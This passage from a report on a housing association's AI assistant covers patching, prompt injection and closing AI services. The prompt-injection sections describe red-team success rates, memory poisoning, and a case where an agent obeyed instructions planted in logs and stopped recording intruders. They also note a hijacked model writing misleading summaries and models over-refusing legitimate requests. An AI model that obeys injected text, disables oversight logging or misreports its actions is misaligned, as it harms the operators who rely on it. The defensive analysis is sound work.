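Suppose the association now runs an open-weight model on its own server. A patch to the serving software doesn't change the weights, but it can change the model's output, because that software rounds the numbers, groups requests, inserts the system prompt and picks each next word. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 arose in this kind of software, and one of them excluded the most likely next word from selection.

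Security fixes often arrive together with other changes. Xu and colleagues note that Ollama does not patch its older versions. An operator on version 0.5.7 who wants the fix in 0.17.1 must also accept every other change made in between. The vLLM project dealt with its copy of the shared flaw by replacing its old engine, the core of the serving software, with a new one. Oligo did not compare the two engines' answers, and the switch could plausibly change the wording of some of them. An operator that rarely updates therefore has more to retest each time, and is more likely to put off the next update.

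The association can avoid weeks of retesting by keeping the old version on a machine with no outside connection, replaying 2,900 logged questions on both versions overnight, and having the automated grader compare the results. At the price used earlier, grading both sets costs about $9. On its own server, the association can also check the log-probabilities of whole saved answers, which would show whether the patch had shifted them more than they normally vary. Staff should still watch the assistant closely after the change, because a replay can miss faults in long conversations.

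### Days of exposure under three policies

The dates of the 2025 Langflow flaw show what each patching policy would have meant for an association that used it. Version 1.3.0 came out on 31 March. The three policies are:

- Immediate: staff run the emergency and regression questions overnight and install the patch on 1 April.
- Staged: staff test for a day, give the new version to 5% of tenants for two days and to half of them for nine, and finish on 13 April.
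- Quarterly: staff install updates on the first day of each quarter. They have already settled the contents of April's update, so the patch waits until 1 July.

The last column of the table applies the same delays to the second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports that attackers were exploiting it within 20 hours of the public advisory.

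| Policy | Time without the fix | Time after a working attack was public (9 April) | Time under attack if attacks start after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 day | None | 4 hours |
| Staged | 13 days | 4 days | 12 days |
| Quarterly | 92 days | 83 days | 91 days |

The quarterly figure is close to the worst case. A patch that arrives at a random point in the quarter waits about 46 days on average, which is still far too long.

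A staged release is less useful for security than for quality. When half the tenants are on the new version, only that half can get worse answers from it. But an attacker needs only one server still running the old version, and can exploit it until the rollout ends.

The immediate policy does more harm if the patch turns out to be bad. If the patch lowered accuracy from 94% to 91%, adding 150 wrong answers a week, and nobody noticed before 13 April, the immediate policy would produce about 257 extra wrong answers by then and the staged policy about 99. Staff can find those tenants in the question log and correct the advice, but they cannot recall a leaked conversation about a violent partner. For a flaw that meets all four of CISA's conditions, the association should therefore install the patch first and finish testing afterwards.

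It can often avoid the choice by cutting off access. Sunkavally advises Langflow users to upgrade or restrict who can reach the server. Only the association's website needs to contact its model server, so a firewall rule can block everyone else within the hour without changing any answers. The staged test can then run for its 13 days at much lower risk. This does not help against a flaw that an attacker can trigger through a tenant's question, because the website passes the question on to the model server.

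Another stopgap is virtual patching, which uses a filter to block the known attack. Dewhurst considers it imperfect and recommends it only to gain time for the real patch.

With CISA's deadlines as a guide, the immediate policy suits flaws that must be fixed within three days, and the staged policy just meets the two-week deadline. Quarterly patching can miss even the two-month deadline, so it suits only the least serious flaws.

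### Whether AI leaves less time to patch

Automox reports that CISA shortened its patching deadlines partly because attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between a patch and an attack. The evidence for that forecast is mixed so far.

Attacks can begin very quickly. The attackers who used the second Langflow flaw within 20 hours had only the advisory to work from, since nobody had yet published a working attack. But the speed observed by the security firm Sysdig does not on its own show that the attackers used AI. The attack needed only a single request to the server, so a skilled person could probably have prepared it in that time.

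Longer records suggest that most of the acceleration came earlier. SecurityBuzz's *AI Pipeline Code Flaw Exposes Patch Cycle Times* cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known attack. The median fell from over 700 days in 2018 to hours in recent years. By 2023, before today's AI systems existed, attackers were already using 44% of exploited flaws within a day. The data may also exaggerate the fall. If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, the medians for recent years leave out flaws that attackers have yet to exploit, and will rise as those slower cases are added.

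Dewhurst says his company has seen attackers use AI to identify the flaw a patch fixes and to build attacks in record time. He gives no figures, and his company sells early warning of such attacks. AI agents have also reportedly used a listed Linux flaw themselves to gain full control of a machine inside an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026). This suggests that agents can carry out such attacks, but doesn't show how soon after disclosure the attacks begin.

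AI also helps defenders somewhat, though the evidence for this is even thinner. KEVIntel uses it to sort reports from its decoy servers, and people then confirm each attack in a laboratory before the company lists it. Part of that checking is meant to catch attacks that aren't real, a problem AI has made worse. Dewhurst describes people who give a language model the few published details of a flaw and ask for a working attack. The model produces something even when the details are insufficient, and defenders can then lose time on it.

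The slowest step in patching is usually the small operator's own installation of the patch. SecurityBuzz puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, which was too slow for the 2025 Langflow flaw even if none of the attackers used AI.

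## Weaknesses in the model that no patch removes

The association's assistant can still go wrong because of what people write to it, even with every patch installed. In prompt injection, a model follows text in a document or message as if it were an instruction. If an assistant sorts the inbox, for example, a contractor's email might contain a line telling it to forward tenants' phone numbers. In a jailbreak, the person using the model writes prompts that get it to break its rules.

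### Instructions and data in one stream

When a tenant asks a question, the association's program joins the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question into one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, but they are tokens too. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a letter can influence that prediction just as the system prompt does.

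In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's surname into a command, an attacker can type a command in place of the surname. The cure is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database never runs the surname as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

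Training reduces the problem without removing it. A model turns its score zᵢ for each possible token into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The probability that a model gives a harmful reply is never exactly zero. Training can make a harmful reply to one particular prompt so unlikely that nobody will ever see it, but attackers can keep writing new prompts, and no training set covers them all.

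The suppliers have said much the same. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent (a model that operates a web browser) is immune to prompt injection, and that a 1% success rate for attacks is still a meaningful risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Models have improved since, but Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that a researcher from OWASP, a software security foundation, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. In October, five specialists quoted in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* agreed that no model is infallible. All five work for security companies, which benefit from that view, but the suppliers concede the same point against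 their own interest.

### Repeated attempts

A system that stays online gives attackers many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1% and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
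| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If one in a thousand of the association's 5,000 weekly questions is an attack, it will receive 500 attacks in just under two years. An attacker using a program could send that many in an afternoon.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The same weakness may let in many attacks while other parts of the system withstand all of them. In a test described in Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about nine of the scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than half the time.

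The formula can therefore overstate the risk in most places and understate it in the weakest one. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on an older model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula works reasonably well for a short series of attempts but greatly overstates the risk for a long one.

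Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker, who learns from failures and can probably reuse an attack that has worked once. But repeated failures may alert the operator. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack is likely to cause some. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have fewer tries and know less about the target than its tests allow.

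### How a fixed model's protection ages

The weights in a snapshot stay the same while attackers improve. OpenAI measured this on GPT-5.1. Human testers found successful prompt injections in 13% of the scenarios in a public competition. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI later trained to find attacks, succeeded in 84% of them on the company's own copy of the competition. Most of GPT-5.1's weaknesses in that test were therefore present before anyone had found them. Outsiders could not necessarily have matched the 84%, because GPT-Red is OpenAI's own tool, but the company expects adversaries to keep adapting.

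One type of direct attack that GPT-Red found worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News (2026). An operator that stayed on a GPT-5.1 snapshot would not get the newer model's resistance, though OpenAI could still update the filters around the older model.

Anthropic ran three sets of tests on both Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5. The figures here are for the models with reasoning on and without extra safeguards:

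| Task | Attempts | Opus 4.8: attacks that succeeded | Opus 5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03%, in 23 scenarios | 0.56%, in 13 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14%, in 7 scenarios | 0.54%, in 1 scenario |
| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5%, in 81 scenarios | 3.70%, in 11 scenarios |

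The newer model did better every time, but the software test probably overstates its improvement. Anthropic prepared that attacker against earlier models and then used it on the latest ones, so the attacks may have been better suited to the earlier models' weaknesses. In the computer use test, the attacker trained directly on the test cases, and the improvement was just as large.

Moving to a newer model doesn't always help this much. In a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and 43.9% for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. A ranking from one set of attacks also may not hold for another. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 versions, at 2.94%, and Sol the highest, at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show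 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

Scores of zero need the same caution. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true share that an attacker could break might be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a program that calls the model through the API does not automatically get the same combination.

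VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test published in February 2026. In July, however, Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time in the coding scenarios. Either the later model was weaker or the later attacks were stronger, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

Testing has to continue after launch for this reason. OpenAI says that it runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout deployment, and reproduces, counters and retests each jailbreak that people report. The number of attacks found is, by itself, a poor measure of such testing. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on successful attacks collected by two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. New attacks succeeded against the model trained on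 the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other in up to 11. The researchers think that many of the collected attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups.

### Open weights that nobody can recall

When OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser in December 2025, it could send the new version to every user. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Copies already downloaded stay unchanged until each operator replaces them, and the maker may not know who the operators are.

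There is little direct evidence on how long old weights remain in use. Hosting companies keep some after a successor appears, as Bedrock is doing with DeepSeek-V3.1. Few of the outdated Ollama servers in the year-long scan moved to a fixed version, but people may replace models more readily than serving software, because a new model is more obviously useful than a security fix. Still, a corrected model may not reach most users quickly.

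Open weights also help attackers prepare. OpenAI says access to its models' internals gives its testers an advantage over outsiders. With open weights, outsiders have much of that access too, and can practise on a private copy as often as they like. The target's logs would contain only the final attempt, so watching for repeated failures becomes a weaker defence. Anyone can also fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can withdraw that copy either.

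For maintainers, the best argument for open weights is that users can repair the model without its maker. In the same Qwen3-4B research, people at three universities built PIPETTE, a training method that rewards an automated attacker for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because they were known to be vulnerable.

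The training did not make the model less useful. It completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, compared with 61.86% before, a difference that could easily be chance. An operator could not retrain a closed model this way after its supplier had retired it. Two IT staff at a housing association probably couldn't retrain an open one either, but one capable group can publish an improved version for everybody else. Each operator would still have to find, test and install that version.

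### What a maintainer can do, and what it costs

**Filters** are the easiest protection to add because the weights stay the same, as when Fable 5 got its new filter. In Anthropic's coding tests, filters that inspect incoming text cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. That rate was still higher than Opus 5's without any filter, so a filter can delay the need to replace an old model but may not make it as safe as its replacement. Filters also need updates. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always find another wording.

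The burden of filtering falls mostly on innocent users. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of the association's questions, it sends 50 a week to staff, which costs $200 at $4 each. If it also catches four out of five real attacks that week, only four of the about 54 messages it stops are attacks, and staff may start releasing stopped messages without checking them. A filter can also help the attacker by blocking information that the user needs. Help Net Security describes a test in which an agent protected by the PromptGuard filter finished only 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack, because the filter threw out whole documents. Strengthening the model's own refusals can also affect legitimate users. On tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

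**Limits on what the system can read and do** are more dependable, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model writes. David C favours giving a model that handles somebody's text no more access than that person has. A visitor who has not logged in can't see a tenant's repair history, so the assistant shouldn't be able to fetch it when answering that visitor. The check has to be in the database or the booking program, because the model may not follow a system prompt that forbids the lookup.

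Clubic reports that a company had asked AI agents to look for attacks in its security logs. Intruders left instructions in the logs, and an agent obeyed them and stopped recording the intruders' activity. An agent that could read the logs but not change how the company kept them would have made the same mistake but done much less harm.

Connected tools deserve a similar review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes the security company Ox Security, which examined MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools or data. It found prompt injection or misleading tool instructions in 22% of the servers it had flagged as suspicious. That figure covers only suspicious servers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is overall. The association could reasonably remove every connector it doesn't use and check the publishers of the rest.

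Memory also needs limits. Some assistants save facts from one conversation to use in later ones, so an instruction planted in memory may take effect weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that researchers, rather than criminals, have carried out most such attacks so far. Restoring an earlier model would not remove the planted text, so staff need to be able to inspect and clear the memory separately. All these limits make the assistant less convenient, because tenants have to log in more often and repeat themselves, and staff have to do the lookups it no longer can.

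**Approval by a person** suits actions that are hard to undo. If the assistant books 300 repairs a week and each takes a minute to approve, staff spend five hours a week on approvals, and a tenant who writes on Friday evening may wait until Monday. The association might therefore let routine bookings through and require approval only to cancel a repair or change a phone number. Staff should see the actual change that the program is about to make, since a hijacked model can write a reassuring summary of it. They also need enough time to read it, or they will start clicking "yes" out of habit.

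**Withdrawing the system from a task** is sometimes the right decision even when it performs well on average. David C advises against using a language model where the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Suppose the association's assistant reads emails from contractors and updates their bank details. If it faced five attacks a week and 1% succeeded, one would succeed about every 20 weeks. At $20,000 per success, the average loss would be $1,000 a week. If 100 such emails arrived each week, staff could handle them for $4 each, or $400 a week.

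A better model might cut the attack success rate to 0.2% and the average loss to $200, and the automated version would look cheaper again. But the association would be relying on a rate measured against today's attacks, and a single successful attack would still cost $20,000. It should leave changes to bank details to staff, who can call the contractor on a number already on file before changing anything.

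## Closing a service that people still rely on

Closing the association's assistant ends all its tasks at once, including some that staff may not know about. Tenants lose functions, such as booking a repair at midnight, and may lose data if their old conversations disappear. Some people also feel distress when a service ends. That is unlikely with a tenancy assistant, but researchers have often recorded it among users of AI companions, which people talk to as friends, partners or counsellors. A closure plan has to deal with each kind of loss separately, because saving conversations doesn't replace the lost functions or relieve the distress.

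### An orderly closure

Suppose the association decides to close its assistant in 12 weeks. A workable plan is:

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks before | Find out who uses the assistant, and for what |
| 10 weeks before | Announce the date, what will stop and where to go instead, and open the download of past conversations |
| 4 weeks before | Open the replacement and test it |
| 2 weeks before | Contact tenants whose urgent cases are still open |
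| Closing day | Stop new conversations, let the last bookings go through, then revoke the access keys |
| 4 weeks after | End downloads, then delete the data or transfer them lawfully |
| Every year after | Renew the web address |

The question log shows what tenants ask, but not how much they depend on this service for the answer. Someone who asks about bin collection can look it up elsewhere, but a deaf tenant who books repairs by typing may have no other way to do it. Staff should therefore compare the requests in the log with the opening hours, languages and formats of the alternatives.

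Sending all 5,000 weekly questions to staff would cost $20,000 a week, at $4 per question. A booking form and a page of current rules could handle many of them for much less. Before tenants depend on the replacement, somebody should test it with the emergency questions, including by calling the gas number at three in the morning.

Staff should contact tenants at risk personally. A woman who told the assistant about a violent partner may assume that someone at the association knows. Staff should phone her rather than write, because her partner might open a letter, and should first ask whether it is safe to talk.

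Deleting the assistant's program does not cancel its key to the supplier's API or its password to the repairs calendar, and copies of both may survive in backups or with a former contractor. Staff have to cancel the key and the password with the organisations that issued them.

The association should keep any records that the law or an open complaint requires, and ask its supplier and contractors to delete their copies of any other records. It should also keep paying for the web address. If the registration lapses, anyone can register it, put up a copy of the assistant and ask tenants for their bank details.

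### What users got in past closures

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, restricted or altered an AI companion. In 11 of them, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. The researchers judged that the company gave users adequate information beforehand in five of these 11 cases, and practical help, such as an export tool or a refund, in three.

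The companion app Soulmate announced its closure in September 2023 (Dawson, *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?*, 2023). In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of a robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, ran out of money. The robots would probably stop working within days, Axios reported (*Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024). Moxie cost $799, according to *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend* (International Business Times), which also gives the refund terms. Embodied later said its online service would end on 30 January (Robots-Blog, *OpenMoxie Release*).

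The Ai Pin, Humane's $700 assistant, went offline even though HP was buying the company for $116 million, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025). PC Gamer's *The $699 'AI pin' that launched less than a year ago* gives the cut-off for refunds. Woebot, a therapy chatbot, closed more gradually, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) describes.

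OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, it reversed the first withdrawal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) says that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second withdrawal and left API access unchanged at the time.

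| Service | Notice | What stopped | What users got back | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | The whole app | No export, refund or other practical help found | Do and colleagues |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | "Within days" at first, about seven weeks in the end | Everything that needed Embodied's servers | Refunds for purchases in the last 30 days, and software for a home server | International Business Times, Robots-Blog |
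| Ai Pin, 28 February 2025 | 10 days | Calls, messages, AI answers and online storage | Downloads until closure; refunds for pins shipped since 15 November 2024 | MacRumors, PC Gamer |
| Woebot, 30 June 2025 | About nine weeks | The app | Downloads until closure | HLTH |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Little or none | Access to the model | The model, after protests | Techzine |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | 15 days | Access to the model | Old conversations, with newer models answering | OpenAI |

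Humane's refund terms excluded its earliest customers. Someone whose pin shipped on 14 November got no refund after about three and a half months of use. Woebot's users had time to download their conversations and look for other help, and the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July, a month after the app closed.

Companies subject to the same rules can treat users differently when they close a service. New Chinese rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect on 15 July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companion features that day, according to Sixth Tone, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. Doubao's servers are not connected to the sister app's, so the move was probably not automatic, even though both apps belong to ByteDance.

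Users lose less functionality when a service closes if its replacement already exists. Forristal's *The AI graveyard* reports that OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026 after moving the browser's most useful features into ChatGPT.

### How users respond

#### Changes on Reddit

Do and colleagues had enough data to study 19 of their 30 events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the affected products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software marked each post or comment that showed signs of anxiety, stress, suicidal thinking or other distress. They then compared the daily shares of marked texts with the trend before the event, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for events that affected everyone.

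| Sign of distress | Immediate rise in odds after an average event | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |

Odds are the share of texts with the sign divided by the share without it. If 2% of posts showed suicidal expression before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that share to about 2.2%. The range for suicidal expression includes no change.

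Practical help from the company seemed to matter. Where it offered none, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than where it offered some, although the 95% range runs from 7% to 108%. The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more after events that removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model or a kind of conversation, than after other events.

Advance notice made no clear difference to users' immediate reactions, but that is a poor reason to give less of it. The researchers sorted notice into only two categories and counted Soulmate's single week as adequate, so their analysis can't distinguish the effect of one week's notice from that of nine.

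The results are a more reliable measure of the mood on forums than of users' health. Where users kept their companion in some form, Do and colleagues included only events with a documented negative reaction, which made them more likely to find an increase in distress. Upset people may also post more often after a closure, which would raise the daily share even if no individual felt worse. The software works from words and short phrases, so it might mistake "they killed her", written about an app, for a sign of suicidal thinking.

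Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* describes a separate analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts, which has the same weakness. After major model changes, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's forums and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's.

#### What users say

Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days around the app's closure. Most described the loss as a real or metaphorical death. Most also coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another platform, so an export tool would have helped them rebuild their companions as well as keep a record of them. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University. People with little attachment to the app had less reason to take part, so the study can't show what share of all users grieved.

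Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 but kept running. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. Users who had already stopped using the app might have answered differently.

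Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X that carried the hashtag of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The posts covered much more than attachment, including changes in the model's behaviour, whether its replacement was good enough and how OpenAI had made its decision. However, a campaign hashtag mostly attracts supporters, and one person can post hundreds of times. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) gives examples of complaints about both emotional loss and poor performance from the first withdrawal. A better model might satisfy the person who found that the new version reasoned badly, but not the one who had lost "a friend of my heart".

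The evidence on children is thinner. A case study by Cagiltay and colleagues, as summarised by Do and colleagues, found that the abrupt closure placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on Moxie families. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) surveyed 72 American adults after they watched a four-minute video of children reacting to the closure. For the video, the researchers chose four clips that showed distress, so the answers show how adults assign responsibility after seeing upset children, but not how most Moxie owners reacted.

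The better evidence for giving notice comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, also summarised by Do and colleagues. People who were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. Self-selection in online forums can't explain that difference, though people may care less about a conversation in an experiment than about a companion they have had for several years.

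*“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of several companion communities, found that users generally got more closure from endings they chose than from abrupt ones imposed by a company. A company with a fixed closing date can still give users some choice. It can say plainly that the change is permanent, offer a last conversation and let people delete their accounts when they are ready. One GPT-4o user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) regretted not having a last conversation: "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

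### Keeping a service running without its operator

Four technical or commercial arrangements can restore the functions users lose when a service closes, which a farewell cannot do. Each depends on work that an operator in financial trouble may no longer be able to pay for.

| Arrangement | What the operator needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Offline mode | Software that runs on the device, tested with the network switched off |
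| Release of the server software | The right to publish every part, a final update for the devices and instructions that users can follow |
| Deposit of code with a third party | A complete, current copy, a tested way to rebuild the service and a contract that says when the holder may release it |
| Transfer to a new operator | A clear right to pass on users' data, and enough money and staff to keep going until the sale |

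Humane told customers that the Ai Pin would still have offline features after the closure, but the only one it named was the battery level (Willison, 2025). A maker's description of its design can also mislead buyers, as Embodied's robot Moxie shows. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing was done on the robot, and mentioned this as a privacy feature. Moxie still couldn't work without Embodied's servers, because a conversation fails if any essential step depends on them. Buyers can learn more by switching off the Wi-Fi and seeing what still works.

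**Code escrow** suits a customer like the association. The contractor that built its assistant could leave a copy of the code with an independent company, which would release it if the contractor went bankrupt or stopped providing support. A copy that is two years old, or that nobody has tried to rebuild, may be useless. The contractor cannot deposit a supplier's model weights, because it never had them, so the association would still need a working account with a supplier. It would also need someone able to run the software.

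#### Moxie's local server

Embodied had no such deposit when it announced its closure. Former members of its technical team began building OpenMoxie, a replacement for its servers that would run on a family's own computer. OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* reports that the company also planned to publish the source code so others could repair and extend it.

A family had to connect Moxie to Wi-Fi and install update 24.10.803, which made the robot compatible with OpenMoxie. They then had to set up the server software themselves. Embodied's own service ended on 30 January. A robot left in a cupboard until then could have missed the update, and its owner might have had no way to get it afterwards.

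Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told customers that the company had no support staff and directed them to a Reddit group and a TikTok video. Families that lacked the technical skill or a suitable computer were therefore little better off. Parents also had to handle the technical work at the same time as they explained the closure to their children.

Even a working home server does not do everything the operator did. Moxie still needs a source for its replies, and if that source is a supplier's language model, the family has to pay for it and replace it when the supplier retires it. Embodied had avoided user-made content because its chief executive considered it risky for children. Once the software runs at home and anyone can change it, parents have to judge what is safe for the robot to say, and nobody has a duty to fix security flaws.

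Releasing a service's software is easier if the release is planned before a crisis. When Mozilla closed its virtual meeting service Hubs in 2024, it scheduled the shutdown over several months, and others could continue the software as an open-source project. Hubs was not an AI system, so its users did not also have to find a model.

#### Transferring Character.AI

Embodied looked for another company to take over Moxie but called the outcome uncertain, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, has come much closer to a transfer. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 but kept operating while it looked for a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that users could still export their data or delete their accounts.

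Character.AI needed money and staff to keep its service open during the bankruptcy. It had been losing between $8 million and $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Disney had already hired most of Character.AI's employees in September and let them keep the service running. If losses had continued at the earlier rate, the company would have lost $21 million to $24 million in the 80 days between the filing and the planned completion of the sale. The buyer offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

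The buyer is Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Under the terms described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. There is a backup bidder in case the deal fails. Disney would separately pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. On these terms, adult users would lose no functions or data at the handover, but nothing guarantees that the new owner will leave the characters unchanged.

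The transfer also gives users' intimate conversations to a company they never chose. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data if the business was sold, but another notice on its website said that it did not sell personal information for money. Some of its chatbots had also promised users that their conversations would stay private. The judge therefore ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine the sale on users' behalf.

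Forty attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 39 states and Washington DC, asked for stronger protection, including a way for users to see and delete their data before any sale and limits on how a buyer could use private conversations (WFAE, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data*, 2026). The company's draft contract for bidders included none of their nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

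The later deal with Smirks and Pangs excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. That protects only the children whom Character.AI has identified as minors, so the buyer could still receive the conversations of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The contract also excludes data that the company must legally erase before completion because of a valid request, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). A user who doesn't want the buyer to have their chats should therefore export anything worth keeping, then ask for deletion before the sale closes.

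Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warns that another chatbot may be unable to import an exported file, and that a saved conversation may not preserve how a character behaved.

The sale still needs court approval. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the deal around 31 December. On 3 December, the privacy ombudsman and the attorneys general opposing the sale asked to delay the hearing by seven days, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

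### When closing is the safer choice

Transfers and home servers make sense only if the service is worth keeping. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues studied. Joe Braidwood, a co-founder of the therapy chatbot Yara AI, closed it in 2025 after deciding that it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He said that AI was dangerous, not just inadequate, for people in crisis, including those considering suicide (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*).

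Braidwood's warning is more credible because he had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion, but it is still one founder's judgment. Do and colleagues cite some studies in which conversational AI reduced loneliness or symptoms of depression, and others that found dependence and harm. Closing a therapy chatbot may therefore protect some users and take useful help from others.

Delaying a closure can also harm users. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after using Character.AI, and she sued the company. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Garcia called the change "about three years too late", according to International Business Times UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. The company limited teenagers to two hours a day until the ban took full effect on 25 November. *“Death” of a Chatbot* describes the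 ban as much needed, even though it distressed some of the young people who lost access.

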